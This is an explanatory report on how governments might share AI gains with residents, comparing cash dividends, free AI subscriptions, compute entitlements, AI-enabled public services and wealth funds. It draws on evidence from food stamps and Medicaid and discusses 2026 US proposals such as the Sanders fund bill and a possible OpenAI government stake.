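# Distributing the gains from AI in kind or as cash

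## What can be shared out, and in what forms

A government that collects money from the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) can pass it on to residents as cash or as in-kind transfers, which are particular goods or services. The in-kind options are free use of an AI assistant, a personal claim on computing power, and public services such as tutoring or health care in which AI does part of the work. Other proposals would give people shares in the companies and machines that earn the money. Economists have long compared cash with food stamps and public housing, and much of what they learned applies here. A newer complication is that the companies whose profits would pay for the benefit may also sell it to the state.

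### Why the question arises

The gains from AI go first to the owners of the companies and data centres, and few people own much of either. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the top tenth of the US population holds 93% of all equities. He expects AI to widen the gap because, as machines create more of the value and labour less, most of the new wealth will go to the machines' owners. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes a warning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

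Not all of those gains can be shared without side effects. An AI windfall is profit, share value or tax revenue from AI beyond what was needed to attract the investment. Suppose investors will build a $1 billion data centre only if they expect it to earn $100 million a year, and it earns $250 million. The windfall is $150 million a year. A government can tax part of that and the investors would still have built the data centre, but they wouldn't have built it if they had foreseen a tax of more than $150 million a year.

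In practice, it is hard to tell how much of an investment's earnings are a windfall, because investors' successes must also cover their failures. If one data centre in two earns nothing, the successful one must earn $200 million to make the pair worthwhile, and the windfall shrinks to $50 million. A country with no AI company can still collect a windfall by taxing ordinary firms whose profits grow because they use AI.

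### Four forms of benefit

A cash dividend is an equal, regular, unconditional money payment to every resident or citizen, which the state funds from AI gains. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay each resident $20 a month. A dividend resembles universal basic income. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks follows the World Bank in defining universal basic income as a regular cash payment to individuals with few or no conditions. The name "basic income" suggests enough to live on, but a dividend may be far smaller, and it can rise and fall with the gains.

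Public AI access is free or subsidised use of an AI assistant that the state buys or runs for everyone. In the simplest case, a government buys every resident a year's subscription to a commercial chatbot.

A compute entitlement is a personal claim on a quantity or share of AI computing capacity. Each resident might receive a yearly allowance of tokens, the small units of text that companies use to measure and price the use of language models. Residents could use the allowance on any model they liked and, under some designs, sell it. An entitlement gives its holder a definite amount of capacity, unlike a chatbot subscription, which is a finished product whose limits the supplier sets.

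An AI-enabled public service is one that the state provides with AI doing part of the work. In São Paulo, a large university hospital is testing a prototype that organises clinical information for doctors in Brazil's public health system. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the test among the projects the company funds. The test uses only synthetic or de-identified records, so no patient depends on it yet. Public services could also use AI to provide legal, financial and career advice, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* says could matter most to people whom existing systems serve badly. Residents may benefit from AI-enabled services through shorter waits or better lessons without ever using an AI system themselves.

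Two phrases in this field are easy to misread. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) uses "public AI" to mean publicly accountable systems with open computing power, data and models. Building these is a much larger undertaking than buying subscriptions. A "right to AI" can mean a right to use the technology, which is mainly how OpenAI uses the phrase, or a right to help govern it. The academic paper *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) uses it in the second sense and borrows from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea of a "right to the city".

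### Giving people the capital itself

Equity stakes fall between cash and goods, because a share pays money but is also a particular asset that the state has chosen for its holder. They take two main forms. A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or pay for services. Universal basic capital gives each person their own stake.

Two researchers at the group Epoch AI have put these ideas in order. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider a world after artificial general intelligence, with full robotics, in which most income may come from owning things. They rank proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income:

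- **Philanthropy** gives none. Owners of robots donate because they happen to want to.
- **Universal basic income** gives a little. Citizens vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms operating in their territory.
- **A wealth fund** gives somewhat more. The state votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital** lets citizens cast shareholder votes and collect dividends without the state in between.
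- **Capital with "kill switches"** gives the most. Each citizen owns some equipment and has a device that can shut it down. Trammell and Ho offer this as a limiting case, and they admit that it might sound cartoonish.

Control matters because a promised payment lasts only as long as the people with power keep making it. After the Industrial Revolution, workers could strike, which gave elites a reason to share both income and votes. If robots do all the work, a strike threatens nobody, but the power to vote shares or switch off machines still might. Trammell and Ho also give the counterargument that rich countries already make large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour the market values little, and that these transfers need not stop. Support for disabled and destitute people is better evidence for this than support for the elderly, who vote in large numbers, because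 most taxpayers expect to grow old but do not expect to become disabled or destitute.

Even if control is worth having, people could take a cash payment and buy shares, so it doesn't follow that the state should make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand over capital anyway: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else's political freedom, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small holders. People make the same kinds of arguments about food stamps.

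The ranking is a limited guide to choosing. As the paper says, control has more than one dimension, since a fund that votes one large block of shares may sway a company more than millions of scattered owners would. The paper also leaves public services off the scale. Public AI access and AI-enabled services would probably rank near the bottom, since using them confers no ownership. A compute entitlement is harder to place because its holder controls some of the machine's output, and may be able to sell it, but has no vote on how the company runs.

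A country that puts its windfall in a wealth fund still has to choose between giving people cash and giving them goods or services. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

### How the proposals arose

The proposals fit together awkwardly, partly because they come from separate debates. Universal basic services began as an alternative to basic income. In *Social prosperity for the future* (2017), a group at University College London proposed that the British state extend the principle of free health care and schooling to housing, food, transport and basic communications, including internet access. Free AI access is a natural addition to that list.

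O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues started from the question of who would pay. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), they proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached a substantial fraction of world economic output. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing early. "Windfall" here refers to the size of the profits, so a company could earn well above its required return for years and owe nothing.

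Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved between these forms more than once. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed a national fund that would give every adult both cash and shares. Large companies would pay in 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, and landowners would pay a similar levy in money. He was also backing a trial of cash alone, which paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot.

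By 2024 Altman was suggesting "universal basic compute" instead. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model to use, resell or donate, as he described on a podcast covered in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. In an essay in early 2025 he floated a "compute budget" for all, according to The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*. In spring 2026, in remarks quoted by Weeks, he said that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had and now favoured "collective ownership" in compute, equities or something else. He has also floated giving 5% of OpenAI to a dividend-paying fund, an offer that the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls a bad bargain.

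Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute, and that such schemes would run through infrastructure the AI companies own. The objection about rent is weaker against the 2024 version, because people could sell their slice. The objection about ownership still applies when people can sell, since the price of a slice would depend on what AI companies charge for capacity.

### OpenAI's 2026 paper

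OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes both an in-kind benefit and a citizens' fund. The company presents the document as a starting point for discussion, and its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes each proposal in one line.

The "Right to AI" would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. OpenAI compares widening access to spreading literacy, or to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places, and wants free or low-cost options to be widely available. *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (Outlook Business, 2026) summarizes the goal as affordable access for workers, small businesses, schools and underserved communities. Libraries would serve as access points. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* (Hybrid Horizons), written by a university librarian, welcomes this role but notes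 that libraries get no part in governing the systems.

The right does not extend to the strongest models. In a passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI says that taking part in the AI economy should depend on access to useful, affordable AI, not on access to the most powerful systems. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, had made the same distinction in August 2025 in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, adding that most OpenAI users already rely on the free version. A government considering this right should therefore ask what it would add to the AI people can already use for free.

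OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It could invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, objects in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (2026) that this makes the fund a voluntary collaboration with no mandatory contribution. OpenAI's paper also proposes new taxes on top earners' capital gains, sustained AI profits and automated labour. But The Decoder's summary ties those taxes to keeping existing programmes such as Social Security solvent, so Nemitz's objection holds for the fund.

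Access helps people who could not otherwise use AI, while a fund helps people who do not own any of it. OpenAI continues to support both. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June 2026, set the goals of a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and a chance for all at a meaningful share of the prosperity. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published the same month backs affordable access and work on public wealth funds. A finance ministry with a fixed sum must trade one off against the other, because it cannot pay out or invest the money it spends on subscriptions. No detailed design is available yet, but OpenAI is paying a Brussels think tank to draft a practical framework for the Right to AI and compare models of ownership, with results due in 2027.

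### A country with $2.4 billion to share

A country of 10 million residents that had an AI windfall of $2.4 billion a year to distribute could give each resident $240 a year, or $20 a month. That is also the US list price of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's standard paid subscription. Leaving aside administration costs and bulk discounts, the state could give everyone either the money or the subscription for the same total cost.

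| Form | What the state buys each year | What a resident receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | Nothing; it pays the money out | $240 |
| Public AI access | 10 million subscriptions | A year's use of a paid assistant |
| Compute entitlement | $2.4 billion of computing capacity | $240 of capacity, to use and perhaps to sell |
| AI-enabled public service | For example, tutoring for 1 million pupils | $2,400 of tutoring for each pupil, and nothing direct for anyone else |
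| Public wealth fund | $2.4 billion of shares | $9.60 in the first year, rising by $9.60 each year |

The last row assumes that the fund pays out 4% of its value a year and that its shares otherwise hold their value. Residents would then wait 25 years for a payment of $240, by which time the country would own $60 billion of assets. In the service row, the state can concentrate the money where it expects to do the most good, but most residents then get no benefit they can identify.

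Whoever has to spend the $2.4 billion, or to judge someone else's plan for it, needs answers to these questions:

1. Is there a reason to give a good at all, when people could take the money and buy it themselves?
2. If the state pays cash, who qualifies, and does it pay the windfall out now or build a fund first?
3. If it provides an AI assistant, which one, with what limits on use, and at what price?
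4. If it grants compute, does each person get a fixed quantity or a share of capacity, and may they sell it?
5. If it improves public services, in which ones does AI do enough good to justify the cost?
6. Who gains, once each benefit counts at its recipient value, meaning the cash a person would accept in its place per dollar it costs the state?
7. What will take-up be, that is, what share of eligible people will claim the benefit and use it?
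8. Does the state have the capacity to identify people, buy well, deliver, correct errors and prevent theft?
9. Who will control the systems afterwards, and could the country change supplier without great expense?
10. Which form comes out ahead, and what new evidence would change the answer?

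## When giving a good beats giving money

Economists start by assuming that giving cash is better. A person who receives $240 can spend it on a year's chatbot subscription or on anything else, so the money is worth at least as much to them as the subscription. Gadenne and Singhal (2025), in *The Form of Transfers*, call this the "textbook" view and examine the cases where it fails. Anyone who proposes giving out AI instead of money needs to show that one of those cases applies, and that the gain makes up for the choice recipients lose.

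### Gifts that work like cash

Some in-kind gifts rule out only choices the recipient would not have made anyway. Suppose the state gives Ana and Ben a $240 voucher each for AI services. Ana already spends $300 a year on them. She uses the voucher, pays the remaining $60 herself and has $240 more for rent or food, just as if the state had sent her money. Ben spends $50 a year, and would spend $60 if he received $240 in cash. The voucher gives him $180 more in AI services, and $180 less of everything else, than he would have chosen with cash.

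Ana's voucher is inframarginal, meaning it is no larger than what she would have bought anyway. Hastings and Shapiro (2018) explain in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* why such a benefit should work like cash. A household with income *y* and benefit *b* that spends *f* on the restricted good has *y* − max(0, *f* − *b*) left for other things. If it prefers an *f* larger than *b*, this equals *y* + *b* − *f*, which is also what it would have left if the benefit came in cash. The household therefore makes the same choice either way.

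Most recipients of large food programmes are in Ana's position. Gadenne and Singhal cite estimates that subsidised rice was inframarginal (less than the household would have consumed anyway) for 93% of households in India and 97% in Indonesia. Nearly everyone buys food, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, so a $240 subscription would work like cash for existing subscribers and for few other people.

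Ben would lose nothing if he could sell his voucher at full value, but real resale markets pay less. *What Are Food Stamps Worth?* (Whitmore, 2002) found that US food stamps sold for only about 65% of their face value on the underground market. An AI company can also tie a subscription to one named user, which would make it harder to sell than a paper stamp.

People do not always treat a benefit as cash, even when it is worth less than they already spend on the good. Hastings and Shapiro followed nearly half a million regular customers of a US grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. They tracked spending as households joined or left the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the successor to food stamps, and as new laws changed the size of the benefit. An extra dollar of SNAP raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by no more than 10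 cents. The gap appeared even among households that had been spending more on food than the benefit was worth. Hastings and Shapiro attribute it to mental accounting, the habit of earmarking money by its source.

An AI voucher might therefore lead even Ana to use more AI, which matters if the government wants to encourage use. That wouldn't necessarily make her better off than cash would, because a rise in spending on a good does not measure its value to the buyer. The evidence also conflicts. Using experiments in two states that replaced food stamps with cash, Whitmore found that inframarginal recipients did not change their behaviour.

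### The resident who would pay $90

A resident who already uses a free chatbot might be willing to pay $90 a year for the paid version, which costs $240. If the state buys her the upgrade at the list price, it spends $240 on something worth $90 to her, a recipient value of 0.375 (90 ÷ 240). She would prefer any cash payment above $90. If all 10 million residents were like her, the country would spend $2.4 billion on benefits worth $900 million to them.

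The $90 is the value of only the upgrade. She might value AI as a whole at thousands of dollars a year, but she would keep the free version whatever the state did.

Giving the good can beat giving cash if the state can buy it for less than the recipient can. With cash, she would pay $240, while a national contract might cost far less per person.

| Price the state pays per subscription | Recipient value | Her gain or loss compared with the same money in cash |
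|---|---|---|
| $240 | 0.375 | −$150 |
| $120 | 0.75 | −$30 |
| $90 | 1.00 | $0 |
| $60 | 1.50 | +$30 |
| $30 | 3.00 | +$60 |

Giving her the subscription is better than giving her cash once its price falls below the $90 the upgrade is worth to her, a discount of more than 62.5%. At $60 each, the subscriptions would cost $600 million and leave $1.8 billion to pay out in cash. She would receive the upgrade and $180 in cash, worth $270 to her in total, instead of $240 in cash alone.

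Such a discount is plausible when the market price is well above the cost of serving one more user. Subscription fees help pay for research and model training, which cost no more when another person signs up. Farm advice in poor countries is similar. Gadenne and Singhal report a study in Kenya in which most recipients valued farm advice, poultry and farm supplies at more than their cash equivalents, often at several times what they cost to provide. One likely reason is that a single farmer would have to pay far more for an adviser than a large programme does.

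A supplier will accept only a limited discount, because a national contract replaces the subscriptions it already sells. Suppose 2 million residents would pay $240 for the paid version, 3 million would pay $90, and 5 million would not use it even if it were free. Serving each user costs $30 a year.

- **The supplier's position today.** It sells to 2 million people at $240 and makes a profit of $420 million. If it cut its price to $90 it would have 5 million customers but a profit of only $300 million, so it keeps the price at $240.
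- **The lowest price it would accept.** A contract covering everyone must replace the $420 million profit and pay the $150 million cost of serving 5 million users. That comes to $570 million, or $57 per resident.
- **The value to residents.** Existing subscribers save $480 million, and the 3 million new users get upgrades worth $270 million to them. The total is $750 million, or $75 per resident.

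Any price between $57 and $75 per resident would therefore benefit both sides. The contract creates $180 million of value, all from people who would pay $90 for something that costs $30 to supply. If a government assumed everyone would pay $90 and agreed to that price for all 10 million residents, it would spend $900 million on benefits worth $750 million.

Letting each resident choose between the subscription and its price in cash would ruin the deal in this example. With only 5 million users, the supplier would need $114 for each, and the people who value the upgrade at $90 would take the $114 instead. The universal gift works here because it includes people who would otherwise decline. It also depends on the supplier's market power. If competition had already pushed the price down to about $30, residents with cash could buy the upgrade themselves.

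### What recipients think existing benefits are worth

The $90 is an assumption, but economists have measured how much recipients value older benefits. *When Food Stamps Became Free* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin, 2026) uses a change in the price of food stamps. Until 1979, US households had to pay about 35 cents for each dollar of stamps. When the stamps became free, enrolment rose by about 25%. This suggests that some eligible households valued stamps less than cash or found them hard to claim, since otherwise they would all have been buying them already.

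The increase gives an estimate of what the stamps were worth. About 80% of the people enrolled after the reform would have paid 35 cents for a dollar of stamps, so that dollar was worth between 35 cents and $1 to them. For the other 20%, who joined only when the stamps were free, it was worth between nothing and 35 cents. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of 58 cents. Adding data from a 1970 price change moved the estimate to 59 cents and narrowed the possible range to 42–77 cents.

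Most food stamp recipients would have spent at least the value of their benefits on food anyway, so the lost 41 cents cannot come mainly from unwanted food. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that much of it probably reflects the trouble and stigma of claiming benefits. Whitmore looked only at the 20% to 30% of recipients who would have spent less on food if paid in cash. She estimated that they valued their benefits at 80% of face value.

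Health insurance is harder to value, because poor adults rarely buy it at a market price. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *The Value of Medicaid*, Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer (2019) compared people who gained coverage through the lottery with similar people who did not. They estimated how much other consumption a recipient would give up to keep the insurance. In one method, they valued the measured changes in health and spending, and in two others they inferred the insurance's value by assuming that people choose their medical care sensibly.

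Estimates of what Medicaid was worth to recipients ranged from $793 to $1,675 a year, while the programme spent $3,600 per recipient. Recipients therefore got 22 to 47 cents of value for each dollar spent. Most of the gap exists because uninsured people had already been receiving care without paying its full cost. Medicaid increased the care they received by $879 a year and saved them $569 in medical bills, a total of $1,448. The remaining $2,152, or about 60% of the spending, went to hospitals and others who had previously covered the cost of treating them.

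The same could happen with free chatbots. If a state buys full-price subscriptions for people who already use a chatbot without paying, part of the budget pays for a service the company was already giving them for free.

Before signing a contract, a government could measure how much its residents value the paid version. It could offer that version to random groups at different prices, such as $0, $30, $60 and $120, and count how many people in each group accept.

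### Benefits to other people

People may ignore benefits to others when deciding what to buy. Vaccination protects neighbours, and a better-educated worker may help colleagues, so people left to themselves buy too little vaccination and education. In-kind transfers can correct this. If a subscription costs the state $120 and is worth $90 to its user, it must provide at least $30 of benefit to other people to match cash. If the state paid the list price of $240, that benefit would have to be at least $150.

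It is hard to say where that $150 would come from with a general-purpose assistant. Much of its use probably helps mainly the user, and the $90 already includes that benefit. The case for benefits to other people is stronger for tutoring and preventive health care, which favours AI-enabled public services over subscriptions for everyone. Trammell and Ho's argument about ownership and political freedom also relies on a spillover, because one person's stake in capital would help protect their neighbours, but a chatbot account gives its holder no comparable power.

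Governments should also measure spillovers before relying on them. Many people have justified food stamps by their benefits to children, and earlier research on the programme's introduction found higher birth weights. But Finkelstein and colleagues found no improvement in infant health from the switch to free stamps, and could rule out a gain in birth weight of more than 2%. Other studies have found that children in families with food stamps grew up healthier and better off, so the benefits may appear later in life.

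### Poor choices

A government may think people would spend cash badly, and there is some evidence for this. *Paternalistic Social Assistance* (Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2025) examined two decades of health records of people in South Carolina who received both SNAP food benefits and cash benefits for disability or old age. Emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20% to 30% in the days after the cash arrived, but did not change after SNAP payments. In the paper's model, a government that cares about self-control should always pay part of a fixed budget as food benefits, and the best share may be larger when people have less self-control.

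Some recipients share this worry. In a survey of 1,200 rural Indian households that Gadenne and Singhal discuss, two-thirds preferred food to cash, and many of these feared the money would disappear quickly. Stated preferences are weak evidence, though, because people tend to favour what they already have. In an Ecuadorean experiment that randomly assigned households to cash, food or vouchers, most members of each group wanted to keep the form they had received. A review of studies from many countries also contradicts the common belief that poor people waste cash transfers on alcohol.

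This argument gives little support for giving people an AI subscription. A person with poor self-control might be better off with food than with $20 a month in cash, but that is a reason to give food. The better paternalistic argument for AI is that people who have never used the paid version may not know what it could do for them. If so, they could find out through a free trial of two or three months, at a fraction of the cost. Anyone who still wouldn't pay more than $90 after the trial would be making an informed choice.

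### Reaching the people in need

Giving goods can help the state concentrate its money on people in need when it cannot tell who they are. If it offers cash to anyone who says they are ill, healthy people will claim it, but few of them would claim a wheelchair. Gadenne and Singhal trace this idea to a 1982 paper by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued for giving "indicator goods", which needy people want more than others with the same income do. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate added in 1991 that a basic public version of a good can have a similar effect, because richer people buy something better instead while still paying taxes towards the public version.

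The benefit of reaching the right people can outweigh a large loss of choice. Lieber and Lockwood (2017), in *Targeting with In-kind Transfers*, studied randomised experiments in which three state Medicaid programmes tested more flexible benefits against formal home care. Formal home care tends to attract people who need it, because few healthy people want a stranger to help them wash and dress. Providing care in kind greatly distorted what recipients consumed, but the gain from better targeting appeared to be larger.

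Whether giving people AI beats giving them money depends on who wants AI most and whether people can buy more on top of the public version. Kang and Watt (2026) work out the conditions in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*. They give each person a welfare weight, ω, the social value of giving that person one more dollar, and compare it with α, the social value of a dollar in its best other use. In their model, people also differ in θ, their demand for the good, and everyone can buy the good in a competitive private market.

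If people must choose between the public programme and the private market, the state can do some good whenever ω is greater than α for at least one type of person. It designs an offer that suits this type, and heavier users stay away because accepting would mean giving up their private purchases. If people can top up, heavier users take the offer as well and buy the rest privately. The state must then consider everyone from the intended type upwards, and the programme helps only if, for some level of demand *t*,

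average of ω among people with θ ≥ *t* > α.

Suppose a country's alternative to giving a good is an equal cash dividend, and its population consists of three groups of equal size, with welfare weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. A dollar split equally among them has a social value of 1.0, so α is 1.0.

| | Light users | Medium users | Heavy users | Averages from each group upwards | Does a programme with topping up beat cash? |
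|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neediest people use the good least | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 | No |
| Neediest people use the good most | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 | Yes |

Public housing can be useful in the situation in the top row, because a family living in a public flat cannot easily rent half of another one. AI subscriptions lack that advantage, because anyone with a public account can also open a private one, and a state would find it hard to stop them. Free AI access is therefore a better way to reach poor people than an equal dividend only if poor people want more of it than others do. There is no obvious reason to expect that for a general assistant. Advice on evictions, debt or disability benefits is a better candidate, since people who are not in trouble have little use for it.

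Kang and Watt assume that the private market sells at cost and that the state is as efficient as private suppliers. Their result therefore leaves out any saving from buying in bulk. Such a saving could justify giving a good even when doing so does not help reach the poor.

### Protection against price changes

In-kind transfers provide a form of insurance against rising prices. If the price of rice goes up, a fixed sum of money buys less of it, but a household promised 10 kilograms still receives the full amount. *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* (Gadenne, Norris and colleagues, 2023) shows that people benefit from this insurance when extra income tends to be worth more to them while the price is high, meaning that the covariance between price and the marginal utility of income is positive.

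A study of more than 500,000 Indian households over ten years used calorie intake below the recommended level as a sign that a household was in greater need of money. When the price of rice rose by 10%, the share of households reaching the recommended level fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the drop came entirely from the poorer half. Each additional 100 rupees of subsidised food, about the average benefit, made calorie intake 68% less sensitive to prices.

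Rice takes up 9% of the average Indian household's budget, and nobody can eat less for long without harm, whereas a chatbot upgrade is a small, optional expense for most people. The price of AI of a given quality has also been falling, so a promise of a fixed quantity would be worth less each year, while a promise of money would keep its value. Giving AI in kind would become useful insurance if people came to depend on one supplier that later raised its prices. Even then, the state would only be moving the risk to its own budget, unless its contract fixed the price.

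Whether people receive cash or goods can also affect prices. Cash may raise prices by increasing demand, while goods brought in from outside may lower them by adding to supply. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found both effects in a 2019 study of Mexican villages, which Gadenne and Singhal summarise. The effects appeared in the less developed villages, and goods lowered prices most where local shops faced little competition. In remote Philippine villages, a cash programme raised food prices so much that some children in families outside the programme were worse nourished. Across all the settings economists have studied, the average effect on prices is small or nil.

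Companies sell AI services over the internet and set prices for a world market, so an extra $240 per person in a country of 10 million would probably not change those prices as it might in an isolated village. A free public assistant could still affect what private companies charge, and might even raise their prices. When public pharmacies opened in Chile, private pharmacies raised their prices, apparently because the customers who cared most about price had left and those who remained would pay for quality. AI companies might similarly charge more for premium versions once the state had taken over the basic market.

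### What voters will pay for

The arguments so far compare a good with cash of equal cost, but voters may not offer equal amounts of each. The economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that people want certain necessities, such as food and medical care, to be shared more equally than income. Currie and Gahvari (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* and concluded that the leading explanations for in-kind programmes are paternalism and taxpayers' concern for how the poor live.

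In a survey experiment reported in *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?* (Liscow and Pershing, 2022), Americans overwhelmingly preferred to give poor people a bundle of necessities instead of cash, and explaining the value of free choice did not reverse that preference. They would also support a larger transfer if it came in kind. Respondents below the poverty line preferred cash to an in-kind transfer of equal value, but appeared to prefer the larger in-kind transfer to the smaller cash one.

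The increase in funding has to be large enough to cover the loss in value to recipients. At the 59 cents on the dollar estimated for food stamps, voters would have to fund an in-kind programme 1.7 times the size of the cash programme to leave recipients equally well off. At the 37.5 cents in the $90 example, it would have to be 2.7 times the size, or $6.4 billion a year instead of $2.4 billion. The argument does not apply when a finance ministry's budget is already fixed. Voters also might not count a chatbot subscription as a necessity.

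Voters' wishes to restrict aid may not come mainly from concern for recipients, which is another reason to be cautious about following them. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which members of the US public could limit the choices of SNAP recipients. Participants acted mostly on fixed views about the proper form of aid, or on how they felt about restricting another person's freedom, rather than on concern for the recipients' welfare. They also misjudged what recipients wanted, and so imposed tighter limits than they intended.

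Suppliers can add to the political support. The United States began distributing food in the Great Depression partly to use up farmers' surpluses, and Gadenne and Singhal suggest that the businesses that profit from such programmes help them survive. AI companies could similarly support free subscriptions. That might make the benefit more secure, but it could also prolong the programme after cash had become the better choice.

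### A formula for comparing proposals

A good can be valuable to its users and still be a poor use of public money, because few people claim it or because much of the budget disappears on the way. For a benefit that the state pays for on behalf of every eligible person, the value delivered is:

**Value delivered per dollar budgeted = take-up × share of money that arrives × recipient value**

Take-up measures how many eligible people claim and use the benefit. The share of money that arrives is what is left after administration, error and theft. The figures below are only illustrations.

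| | Take-up | Share that arrives | Recipient value | Value per dollar budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | 95% | 98% | 1.00 | $0.93 |
| Subscription at $240 | 50% | 95% | 0.375 | $0.18 |
| Subscription at $60 | 50% | 95% | 1.50 | $0.71 |

Both subscription rows assume users who would pay $90 for the subscription. When everyone used it and no money went missing, the gift beat cash at any price below $90. With the figures in the table, the price would have to fall below about $46 for the gift to beat cash.

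The formula assumes that the state pays for all 10 million people whether or not they use the service. A contract might instead charge only for active accounts. The state would then spend nothing on people who don't use the service, and the value per dollar spent would be the share that arrives multiplied by recipient value. Low take-up would still mean that the benefit reached few people. A government that expects half its residents to use the service should be willing to pay up to twice as much per active account as it would per resident.

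Recipient value must be the average among people who use the benefit. In the national contract described above, half of the residents had no use for the upgrade, so its average value was $75 across all residents but $150 among users. Multiplying the $75 by a take-up of 50% would count the non-users twice. Estimates based on people's decisions to enrol, such as the 59 cents for food stamps, already account for the time and trouble of claiming, so subtracting that burden again would also count it twice.

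The formula omits benefits to other people and any extra weight the government gives to a dollar that reaches someone poor, so both have to be added separately.

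## Designing a cash dividend

A government that chooses cash must decide where the money comes from, how much to pay out each year, who qualifies and what happens when revenue falls. Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 differ so much on these points that one could pay about 200 times as much per person as the other.

### Two American proposals

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would make the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a national fund. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, suggests paying out 5% of the fund's value each year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

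Two weeks later, news organisations reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. That would fund a one-time payment of about $320 per US household. If the government kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each household would receive about $13 a year.

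| | Sanders bill | OpenAI stake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 50% | 5% |
| Companies covered | All with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | OpenAI |
| Value of the shares | $7 trillion | $42.6 billion |
| Yearly payout | 5% | 4% (assumed) |
| Payment per person per year | About $1,030 | About $5 |

The number of companies that contribute matters more than the percentage each gives. OpenAI wants other AI developers to give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. If every company in the Sanders bill gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and a 4% payout would be $82 per person.

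Neither proposal had advanced far by the autumn. As of August, the Sanders bill had one sponsor and had not moved since it reached the Senate Finance Committee in June, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but even if Democrats controlled that Congress and passed the bill, President Trump could veto it. Trump likes the idea of a public stake, though Vice President JD Vance says he would rather give people shares than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

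In July, Axios described the talks about the OpenAI stake as very preliminary. The White House had released no details by the end of that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### Donated shares

Donated shares are unlikely to discourage investment because each company decides what it can spare, but this also means a government cannot count on getting many. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, points out that a small gift before OpenAI lists on the stock market would cost the company relatively little and earn it political goodwill. Nobody would know what the gift was worth, since unlisted shares have no agreed market price. The government would also probably need permission from Congress to hold them.

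The venture capitalist Brad Gerstner campaigned for a different voluntary route, Trump Accounts, in which the US government invests $1,000 for every citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) explains that the money tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and that nobody can withdraw it until the child turns 18. In remarks published by Fortune (2025), Gerstner said the accounts could "unlock major giving". The billionaires Michael and Susan Dell have promised $6.25 billion to children's accounts.

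AI companies could put shares into the same accounts. The OpenAI stake would be worth about $3,000 per child if it were split among the roughly 14 million children born in those four years, compared with $125 per person if it were split equally among all Americans. A small fund can make a noticeable difference to each recipient if it pays few people. But an adult who loses a job to AI in 2027 would get nothing, because the accounts belong to children.

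### Compulsory shares

Under the Sanders bill, each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The company would pay no cash, but each existing shareholder's percentage stake would fall by half.

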